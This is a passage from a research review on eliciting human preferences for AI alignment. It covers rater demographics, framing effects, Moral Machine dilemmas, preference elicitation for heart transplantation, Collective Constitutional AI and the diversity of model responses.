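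PRISM's sample still leans towards people who are White, Western and educated, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) puts the White share above 65% and the combined share of Britain and the United States above 40%. The two census-matched samples caused part of this imbalance, because they made PRISM more representative of two countries at the expense of the rest of the world. Participants also had to speak English, and only 10% said they were unfamiliar with language models. Community Alignment, a later dataset with about 3,500 raters, is multilingual but covers five countries.

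PRISM's respondents disagreed even about how important it is for a chatbot to share their values. The average importance score was 54 out of 100, and the scores varied so widely that many people must have thought it essential while many others hardly cared. Accuracy, fluency and helpfulness had average scores between 86 and 89.

Because participants chose their own topics, PRISM is less suited to measuring differences between groups. If older people rate a model lower than younger people do, the two groups may have different tastes or may have asked it about different things.

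### How much groups differ

Aroyo and colleagues avoided this problem by having everyone rate the same conversations. Most projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups. For their DICES dataset, they aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and race, though young people ended up overrepresented. This design gives small groups enough members to compare. But the overall result doesn't estimate what Americans think unless researchers weight each group by its share of the population.

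Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings together with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters. They open with a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

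The direction of this difference is easy to believe, given the history of racist murders in the United States. Its size is much less certain, both because the researchers picked the conversation as an illustration and because, with so few raters, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone once they held the other characteristics constant, but they did find effects for combinations of the two. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely to do so than White men. A developer who compared only women with men, or only Asian with White raters, would have missed both results because the differences partly cancel out.

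These combinations explained little more of the variation in the ratings. By one measure, knowing which rater had judged which conversation accounted for about 59% of it. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of the project brought this to about 60%, and allowing race to combine with the other characteristics left it there. Some groups were also tiny, with only ten Indigenous raters, for example. The effect of age is unclear, because the study's text reports fewer "safe" ratings from older people while a figure caption reports fewer "unsafe" ones.

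Researchers may also narrow the pool of respondents after collecting ratings. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable. They looked for people who rushed, kept giving the same answer or disagreed with others unusually often, then checked their responses by hand. The manual check matters because someone from a small group may have good reason to disagree often.

What people believe can matter more than which group they belong to. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five were hostile to Black people, five used African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs.

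Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and White participants gave them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the average). The two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. But people who scored higher on the racist-beliefs scale tended to rate the posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). Political conservatism had weaker correlations with the same ratings, at −0.37 and −0.44.

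These strong correlations partly reflect how similar the questions were. The scale measures whether people deny that racism is a problem, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism wasn't a big deal. Someone who agrees with that post will naturally find it inoffensive and score high on the scale. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, measured each attitude with a single question. The relationship had the same direction but looked weaker.

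Sap and colleagues expected White raters to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. Raters' racist beliefs were only slightly related (0.09) to how racist they found these posts, though the same beliefs mattered greatly for another kind of text.

The choice of raters can affect software trained on their ratings. For the anti-Black posts, Sap and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial system for detecting toxic text. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result is a reason to check such a system, but it doesn't prove that the system learned from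 prejudiced raters.

Xu and Jurgens conclude from the wider literature that the effect of raters' identity on their answers depends on the task. Studies have linked raters' race, gender and politics to their judgments of toxicity, but raters' backgrounds don't consistently explain their answers about whether two words are similar or one sentence implies another. Moral values seem to influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does.

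In a study of everyday advice, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found hardly any differences between groups. They collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 raters on 2,262 dilemmas, with ten people judging each one. In one dilemma, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit to being afraid too. They then calculated how often each group preferred the action that showed a given trait, such as empathy.

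Raters from England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men chose it 43% of the time and women 41%. The largest difference between sizeable groups was also small. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54 did so 41% of the time.

Each of these figures is an average over hundreds of dilemmas, which could hide disagreement about particular ones. If one group chose empathy in 80% of family dilemmas and 20% of work dilemmas, and another group did the reverse, both would average 50%. Almost all the raters also lived in one of two similar English-speaking countries. The result is evidence against a general difference in how empathetic these groups want advice to be, but they could still differ on a single question, such as Homan and colleagues' lynching example.

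Even when groups clearly differ in their answers, models trained on those answers may not behave differently. Ali and colleagues later tested whether such models do, using ratings from Americans and Germans.

### From a group average to one person

Sap and colleagues found that the average ratings of Black and White participants differed by about 0.3 standard deviations. If two equally large groups differ by that much, group membership explains about 2% of the variation in ratings. Each group's average is 0.15 standard deviations from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.15², or 0.0225. The variance within each group is 1, so the total variance is 1.0225, and 0.0225/1.0225 is about 0.02.

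If we pick one person at random from each group, the difference between their ratings averages 0.3, with a standard deviation across pairs of √2, or about 1.41. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the person from the higher group gives the higher rating only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Only 13% of participants in Sap and colleagues' sample were Black, so with a gap of this size, race would explain about 1% of the variation in offensiveness ratings. Scores on their racist-beliefs scale had a correlation of −0.51 with those ratings, which means they explained 26% of the variation.

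A gap of 0.3 standard deviations can still matter, especially at the extremes. Suppose people complain only about answers whose offensiveness they rate at least two standard deviations above the lower group's average. About 2.3% of the lower group would complain, compared with 4.5% of the higher group. A company that counts complaints would see nearly twice as many from the higher group, even though most members of the two groups feel much the same.

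Small differences also add up over many questions. A guess about which of the two groups someone belongs to would be right 56% of the time based on a single rating, and 93% of the time based on 100 unrelated questions that each showed the same gap. This helps explain a result from Agarwal and colleagues, who used a large international survey of values. A simple statistical model given all of a person's answers identified which of five countries the person came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Country could still be a poor predictor of that person's answer to any one question.

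Xu and Jurgens warn about the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from facts about groups. In the classic example, published by the sociologist W. S. Robinson in 1950, American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants themselves were less likely to be able to read. Immigrants tended to settle in states where existing residents were more literate.

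Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how well a language model could predict individual answers from group membership. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained Meta's openly available Llama 3 model to predict each person's judgments. One version received only the text, another received the text and the person's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an arbitrary ID number for the person.

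For people whose other judgments were in the training data, the demographic details improved the model's predictions somewhat. The ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial gain. For people who weren't in the training data, demographics made almost no difference. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gain from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of characteristics. If a dataset has only one Asian man in his sixties without a degree, that description identifies him as well as an ID number would, so the model can learn his habits without learning anything about Asian men in their sixties.

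A model might do better if it can send judgments by people from different groups to different parts of its network. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. On a toxicity dataset with more than 17,000 raters, it made smaller errors than competing models for every demographic group. It also did well on other datasets where raters disagreed a lot.

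However, the model also learned a separate profile of each rater. The overlap between raters in training and testing was 40% in the toxicity dataset and between 85% and 92% in the other four, so the model's predictions may have benefited from training on many of the same people. Orlikowski and colleagues' test with entirely new people is more relevant to a developer who hopes to replace respondents with a model told to answer as a 45-year-old Hispanic woman, for example. Their results give little reason to trust such a substitute. Group averages can still show whom an answer is likely to offend, if real members of the group supplied the ratings.

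### Answering for oneself or for others

After choosing respondents, a developer still has to tell them whose view to give. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job in another city to care for her father. One possible reply encourages her to go home, and another helps her arrange paid care. The same respondent could judge these replies in at least four capacities.

| Capacity | Question | What the answer reports |
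|---|---|---|
| For oneself | Which reply would you want? | The respondent's own preference |
| As an informant about a country | Which reply is more typical of values in your country? | A belief about fellow citizens |
| As a guess about another group | Which reply would people over 70 choose? | A belief about people unlike oneself |
| Without knowing one's position | Which rule should the chatbot follow if you could turn out to be the daughter or the father? | A view of what is fair to everyone |

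A respondent might want paid care for her own family, believe that most of her compatriots favour going home, and think that a chatbot should lay out both options. These answers don't contradict one another, but a developer who combines them as if they answered the same question will get a number that can't be interpreted.

Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn real people's survey answers into PLURAL, a dataset of about 500,000 synthetic comparisons of chatbot replies. They trained models on it to reflect the values of particular countries. To test the dataset, they recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan and asked them to judge replies by their country's values rather than their own preferences: "Which response is more typical of values commonly held in [Country]?" The evaluators judged the trained models' replies more representative of their country than those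 of the comparison models.

The researchers asked about typical values because a small group of Prolific workers can't represent a whole country. Someone who disagrees with most compatriots may still know what they think, so a few dozen informants could in principle replace a much larger sample. The method depends on those informants being right. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) that the vast majority of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but greatly underestimated how many similar men agreed. An evaluator with the same mistaken belief would overestimate how typical a conservative reply is.

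The survey respondents behind the training data had spoken for themselves, but the evaluators reported what they thought was typical. A model that exaggerated a national stereotype could therefore do well with the evaluators and still misrepresent the survey. The researchers also chose the 36 prompts on which the competing models' scores differed most, so the evaluators saw larger differences than an ordinary user would.

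In vicarious annotation, people guess how another group would respond. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Tharindu Cyril Weerasooriya and colleagues asked Republicans, Democrats and independents whether political comments offended them, and whether the same comments would offend people with other political leanings. Neither the raters nor language models could reliably predict the other groups' reactions.

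Developers may ask for such guesses without meaning to. A contractor who has to say whether a reply "would upset users" must imagine those users, who may be older, poorer or more religious than the contractor. A developer can easily check the guesses by asking some of those users for their own reactions. Wrong guesses are poor substitutes for the users' answers, but they still show how one group misunderstands another.

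The last capacity comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that people choose the principles of a fair society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. Laura Weidinger and colleagues applied the idea to AI in five studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Participants belonged to small groups whose members harvested trees, some in much better fields than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow, either to increase the group's total harvest by helping those already doing well or to give priority to the worst-off member.

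Participants who chose without knowing which field they had were more likely than those who knew to give priority to the worst-off, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Their attitudes to risk didn't adequately account for the difference, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that they were just insuring themselves against a bad field. When they later learned their position and could choose again, they were more likely than the others to keep their original choice.

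The veil works well here because everyone wants more trees and only their starting positions differ. Many disputes about chatbots arise because people want different things. A devout person can't easily set aside their faith while deciding whether a chatbot should tell religious jokes, and without it they might have no reason to object. The researcher also chooses which principles to offer and which facts to hide. Weidinger and colleagues' method is therefore better suited to dividing benefits and burdens than to deciding what counts as offensive.

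### Reminders of identity and setting

Respondents can change the capacity in which they answer without being asked to. In 1968, a year after deadly unrest in Detroit, interviewers asked Black residents of the city whether they could trust most White people, some or none. Of those questioned by a White interviewer, 35% said they could trust most, compared with 7% of those questioned by a Black interviewer. Some residents may have been polite to White interviewers and some may have wanted to show solidarity with Black ones, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

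Most people who rate chatbot answers do so alone at a screen, where no interviewer can influence them. Interviewer influence may return when developers reuse older data. The international survey behind PLURAL, for example, relied on face-to-face interviews, often about religion, family and politics.

A party label can have a similar effect. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare policy. Without a party label, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen added that one party supported the policy, students followed their own party almost regardless of the policy's content, yet they attributed their views to that content.

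Later research found weaker effects of party cues. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock gave people descriptions of policies along with the positions of party politicians. The descriptions influenced their opinions at least as much as the party positions did. Party labels probably matter most when people have little other information. A respondent comparing two long chatbot answers about an unfamiliar tax may have little, so a mention of one party in the first sentence could decide the choice. A developer can test this by showing some respondents the same answers without the party's name.

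The evidence for subtler reminders of group identity is weaker. Travis Carter, Melissa Ferguson and Ran Hassin reported in 2011 that a brief look at an American flag moved people towards the Republican Party, with effects that lasted for months. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated one of the flag experiments in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), with more than 6,000 participants across 36 samples, and found no effect. Developers have more reason to worry about who appears to be asking, and about labels that show people which side they are on, than about a flag on the screen.

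The language of a question can also affect the answer. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Albert Costa and colleagues asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. In one experiment, 18% of those who read the dilemma in their native language said yes, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. When saving the five required only pulling a switch, about 80% agreed in either language. The researchers suggested that a foreign language weakens people's emotional reaction to the idea of pushing someone.

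The effect doesn't appear in every group. Franziska Čavar and Agnieszka Tytus (2018) didn't find it among Croatian speakers who were highly proficient in German and well integrated into German-speaking society. People who use a second language every day may react to it much as they do to their first. A meta-analysis by Circi and colleagues (2021) still found an effect on average across many experiments.

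This complicates international comparisons in datasets like PRISM, where everyone used English. If Mexican and British participants judge a moral question differently, they may have different values, or the Mexican participants may feel less strongly about a story in a second language. Asking everyone in their native language avoids this problem, but a translated question may not mean quite the same thing, which survey researchers call a failure of measurement invariance. Before attributing the difference to culture, a developer could randomly assign bilingual participants to either language and see how much their answers change.

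## Choosing what people judge

The developer of a health chatbot could ask respondents to judge one user's case, the results of serving thousands of users, a rule for the chatbot to follow, or replies it has written.

| What people judge | Example | What the answer can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Should the chatbot tell this anxious user that the lump could be cancer? | How people weigh the details of a concrete situation | Whether they would want the same choice as a rule |
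| An overall outcome | Is it worth sending 200 healthy users to a doctor to get ten more sick ones there in time? | Which results people would give up for others | Whether they accept the way the results come about |
| A general principle | Should a chatbot always be frank about health risks? | What people will support as a rule | What they mean by it, and when they would make an exception |
| An AI response | Which of these two replies is better? | How people react to an actual text | Any preference on which the replies don't differ |

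One person's answers to these questions can seem to conflict. Someone may support frankness as a principle and still choose the gentler of two replies, because they thought of a frightened reader only when they read the replies.

### Choosing who dies in a crash

The best-known collection of judgments about single cases comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues report about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

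Each dilemma showed two groups, and the visitor had to let one of them die. The dilemmas varied in nine ways, including how many people would die, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers estimated how much age mattered from visitors' choices, using conjoint analysis, a statistical method that measures how much one characteristic changes people's choices, averaged over the other characteristics. If visitors spared the younger group 75% of the time and the older group 25%, the effect of age would be 50 percentage points.

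This method shows which consideration people put first when two conflict, as when a car can save either three elderly people or two children. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. Respondents also tended to save people of high status and, less strongly, women. But a respondent who thought the car should ignore gender had no way to say so.

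Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each characteristic of the people at risk, such as gender. Among those who had to choose which group to save, 87.7% chose women over men. The others could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

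Because Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two versions at random, both groups should have held similar views. Only about 2% of the second group wanted a car to favour either gender, so at least 85% of the first group probably chose women only because they had to choose. Their answers show how people break a tie, which is different from what they want a manufacturer to build.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, objected to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) because the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. An equally accurate third option would have been for the car to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive.

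Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option when the people differed in gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or social status (84.7%). But when they differed in whether they were crossing legally, 53.1% now preferred to save those who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues calculate that the new wording lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

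They also had unpublished data that avoided the problem. After judging 13 dilemmas, visitors to the Moral Machine could set a slider for each characteristic, where the midpoint meant it shouldn't count. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint, although the same people's choices in the dilemmas had favoured saving high-status people. For age, most people still wanted to save the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents had wanted equal treatment.

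The two sides therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Most people reject discrimination by gender, fitness or status when given the option, and the forced choices were seriously misleading about status. The two sides still disagree about age. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have kept some people close to those choices. Bigman and Gray's wording may have pushed people away from them.

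Part of the disagreement comes from what people were judging. "Treat both groups equally" is a general rule for cars, but a person judging a single crash still has to decide who dies. In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, over one that also considered personal characteristics. A developer who wants to know which rule people would accept should ask about the rule as well as the cases.

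### Comparing results instead of decisions

A rule can also have consequences that its supporters don't foresee. For example, giving donated hearts to the sickest patients first reduces deaths on the waiting list, but those patients may not live long after the operation. Earlier studies of kidney allocation asked people which of two patients should have priority, and the consultation for the current US lung allocation system asked which patient characteristics should matter more. In both cases, respondents judged how to prioritize patients without seeing what the results would be.

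*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people to compare two hypothetical sets of results for the whole US system, and used a computer to find a policy that produces the results they prefer. In one example, option B gained 10.4 years of life per donated heart, compared with 9.7 for option A, and prevented 692 deaths a year on the waiting list. But it meant 55 fewer transplants a year for people from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could choose either option or say the comparison was too close to decide.

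Each option listed six results: years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who received a heart within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travelled. The researchers assumed that a person's overall satisfaction, or utility, is a weighted sum:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Each x is a result on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and each w is the weight the person gives that result. The weights add up to 1.

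Every answer rules out some weights. In a simpler case with only two results, years of life have weight w and fairness has weight 1 − w. Option A scores 0.8 on years of life and 0.3 on fairness, and option B scores 0.5 and 0.7. Someone who prefers A must have a w above 4/7, or about 0.57, because B has the higher total when w is lower. The next question can split the remaining range, from 0.57 to 1, near its middle. The researchers' algorithm does something similar with six weights. After at most 30 such questions, it switches to a slower method that is guaranteed to finish if the person answers consistently.

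The 26 people who finished needed between 17 and 74 comparisons, with an average of 39.8. Each then answered ten more questions, and the estimated weights predicted 75.8% of those answers. Predictions were more accurate when one option was clearly ahead. Thirteen people had explained some of their choices in writing, but language models given these explanations predicted their answers less accurately than the estimated weights did.

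The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, about 0.1 each for the transplant rates of people from disadvantaged communities and people whose biology makes them hard to match, and 0.04 for distance. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to maximise utility with these weights and tested it in a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the utility possible for a planner who knew every future donor and patient, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

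These percentages measure success by the average preferences of those 26 people, whom the researchers recruited from academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The results leave out another 22 people who gave up on the survey after about eight questions on average. The current policy was never designed to maximise these people's utility, so its 66% doesn't mean that it satisfies two-thirds of what Americans want.

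Much of the improvement also didn't depend on the survey's details. A simple policy that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life reached 92%. The current policy had a utility of 0.308, the simple one 0.430 and the new one 0.441, so the simple policy achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. The survey mainly helped by supporting the goal of saving years of life and by adjusting the policy in favour of disadvantaged patients. People from disadvantaged communities had a transplant rate of 66.2% under the new policy and 60.8% under the simple one.

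A weighted sum can't represent a limit, such as refusing any plan that leaves one group below a minimum, however many lives it saves elsewhere. The researchers accepted this simplification to keep the number of questions manageable. They prove that if a person's utility could take any form in which better results never lower it, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of results.

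Totals also don't show how a policy reaches them. None of the six results mentioned patients' ages, but a policy that maximises years gained may well favour younger patients, who often have more years ahead of them. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents did not want self-driving cars to favour younger people. They might accept it in medicine, but a survey about totals can't show whether they would. A developer could check by showing respondents some of the decisions that would follow from their preferred policy.

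### Putting principles into words

People can also state directly what rules they want an AI system to follow. Anthropic's Constitutional AI can train a model on such rules. A language model gets a list of written principles, called a constitution, and picks whichever of two responses better fits a principle. These picks replace some human comparisons in training.

Saffron Huang and colleagues asked the public to help write such a list in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a joint project of Anthropic and CIP. About 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The voting software identified two groups whose members tended to vote alike. The researchers kept statements with broad support in both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for a model.

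The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and it did about as well as that model on language and mathematics.

Selecting statements that both groups supported makes a constitution easier to defend, but it leaves out the questions people disagree about most. For example, the groups split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. A model still has to respond when a user asks about compulsory vaccination, and the constitution gives it little guidance on which side to favour. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other attempt at public participation in Constitutional AI, and they note that this one included only people from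 the United States.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise on its Model Spec worked in the opposite direction, using people's rankings of responses to revise the written rules. This grounds the rules in concrete examples, but rankings don't record reasons, so the same ranking can fit several rules. OpenAI didn't adopt every proposed change. For example, it held back on allowing political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale targeting.

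Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied 1,500 statements from the PRISM survey to find out what people ask for when nobody gives them a list of values. Participants had imagined instructing an AI model and had described in two to five sentences how it should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most of the other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of participants.

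If the survey had offered "truthfulness" as a box to tick, all of those 49% could have ticked it and appeared to agree. In their own words, some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinions, and some a chatbot that shares unpopular views. A chatbot asked about a fashionable diet that most doctors reject might have to disappoint one of these groups to please another. Participants also disagreed openly about whether a chatbot should seem human and how strict its safety restrictions should be.

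Many participants distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do when a user asks. Someone might want it to sound like a machine by default but play a character on request. If a survey offers only "human-like" and "not human-like", this person has to misreport their view. A comparison of two replies has the same problem unless the developer shows both situations, with and without the user's request.

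Open questions have the opposite weakness, because people leave out what doesn't come to mind. The statements averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as first thoughts. The 49% are therefore the people who thought to mention truthfulness. Many others surely want it too, because participants rated accuracy highly when the same survey asked about it directly.

Someone also has to interpret the statements. When two people independently sorted a tenth of them by the values they expressed, their agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer could use open answers to find which options a survey needs, then ask everyone about those options.

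### When every response is alike

Comparing AI responses avoids some of these problems of interpretation, because people react to the text that a user would read. But they can only choose among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the two replies are both secular, both groups have to choose on other grounds, such as warmth.

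The Bradley-Terry model makes the problem easy to see, because only the difference between two scores matters. Suppose a person's score for a reply is a·F + b·W, where F is how religious the reply is, W is how warm it is, and a and b are how much the person cares about each. The difference between replies A and B is then:

a(F_A − F_B) + b(W_A − W_B)

If the replies are equally religious, the first term is zero whatever the value of a, so no number of these comparisons would show how much people want religious replies. Recruiting a more diverse group of respondents wouldn't help either.

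To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast. In most sets, the responses varied along one of two scales that account for much of the variation in an international survey of values. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

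People in every country varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the responses. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell on the secular side of one scale and the self-expressive side of the other, where only 41% of people's scores fell. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded responses.

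The 41% figure comes from two scales and 60 requests that the researchers selected, so it doesn't measure how many people dislike their chatbot. Participants may also have chosen a response for its style. But if models lean the same way on such ordinary requests, adding more models to a comparison will add little variety to the responses people choose from.

Developers usually get several responses by running a model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues collected four responses this way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, on average across models. If the chance were the same for every request, each response would have had about a 4% chance of being traditional, and a respondent would have to read about 23 responses to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. More randomness didn't reliably help, because a model can express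 the same values in many ways.

To solve this, the researchers used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely to appear there. They had one model write all four responses together and told it to "represent diverse values". Although the instruction didn't mention religion, tradition or security, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded response rose from 30% to 53%.

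The researchers also tested whether models could learn more from these sets. They paired requests from PRISM with responses from one model, the original responses from 21 models, or negatively correlated responses from one model. GPT-4o then acted as a respondent with a fixed preference, such as for the more traditional response, and the researchers trained models on its picks.

With either kind of ordinary response, the trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. With negatively correlated responses, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Learning improved even for secular values, because a model can't learn to prefer secular responses from sets in which every response is secular.

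GPT-4o both made the picks and graded the trained models. On 120 comparisons, it matched the researchers' hand labels 86% of the time for traditional and secular values and 78% of the time for the other scale. Using the same judge throughout makes the comparison between the three sets of responses fair. The test shows that more varied responses let a model learn a preference that less varied ones did not reveal. However, real people's preferences are less consistent than those of a judge with one fixed aim, and nobody asked people whether they liked the trained models better.

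The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, who were separate from the 15,000 in the survey. About two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. For 44% of the comparisons, people explained their choice, which helps to show whether they were responding to a response's values or to something else, such as its length. At least ten people compared the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their opinions differ.

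Responses written to differ in their values may appeal to few people, and the contrast may draw attention to values that a user would otherwise ignore. In the first round of each conversation, Community Alignment showed the model's ordinary answer alongside three responses from negatively correlated sampling, which allows a useful comparison. If most people choose the ordinary answer, the developer has evidence that they prefer it to real alternatives.

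## Wording the question and choosing the answer format

Suppose a developer is deciding whether its chatbot should answer questions about medicine doses. It could ask people whether they would accept answers that are right 95% of the time, or answers that are wrong 5% of the time, and both versions would describe the same chatbot. The developer could also ask about helping patients who can't reach a doctor, or about giving advice that no doctor has checked. Both descriptions can be true, but each brings a different reason to mind.

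A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same facts or options differently. If support falls when "right 95% of the time" becomes "wrong 5% of the time", the change is an artefact, because respondents have no new reason to object. If support rises when the question mentions patients without a doctor, people may care about those patients but not have thought of them before. Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer from the few considerations that come to mind would predict this. In that case, the developer learns something about what people value and shouldn't discard the change as error.

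### The same facts in different words

In the best-known experiment on framing, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 Americans. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the programme 400 people would die, and the gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the first group and 22% of the second.

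Each person read only one version, so these figures don't show exactly how many people would change their answer with the wording. The share is at least 50%, the difference between 72% and 22%. It could be as high as 94% if everyone who chose certainty in the second group would have gambled in the first.

The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton concluded in 2016 that framing leaves about 80% of moral judgments unchanged, because the typical gap between groups given different framings was about 20 points. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a gap between two groups can't show how many judgments stay the same. A 20-point gap means that at least 20% of people would change their answer, and perhaps many more.

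McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral situation. In experiments where different people read each version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, and many published results fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers used a standard method to adjust for studies that were probably never published, the average effect fell to 0.22.

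An average shift doesn't show how often framing reverses a verdict, but we can work out when it would. If opinion is evenly divided and people's leanings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 would produce 60% support under one wording and 40% under the other, while the corrected effect of 0.22 would produce about 54% and 46%. A shift of the smaller size reverses the majority only if opinion is within about four points of an even split. On other questions, it changes the size of the majority or moves people's ratings without changing which side they are on.

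The original disease problem result is therefore a poor guide to the usual size of a framing effect. Its swing from 72% to 22% is an effect of well over one standard deviation, whereas repetitions of the same problem averaged 0.55 standard deviations, even before any correction, and other scenarios averaged 0.46. The effect was about as large in scenarios where no lives were at stake, so a developer can't assume that lower-stakes questions avoid it.

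There is much less evidence about ratings of AI material. In a survey for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), only 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts, where the prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. This test is too small to show how often wording changes such ratings.

Some critics deny that the versions in these experiments mean the same thing. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes that programme better than one in which 400 die. When he wrote "exactly 200", the framing effect disappeared. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson then ran the test with larger samples and still found the effect when the wording included "exactly".

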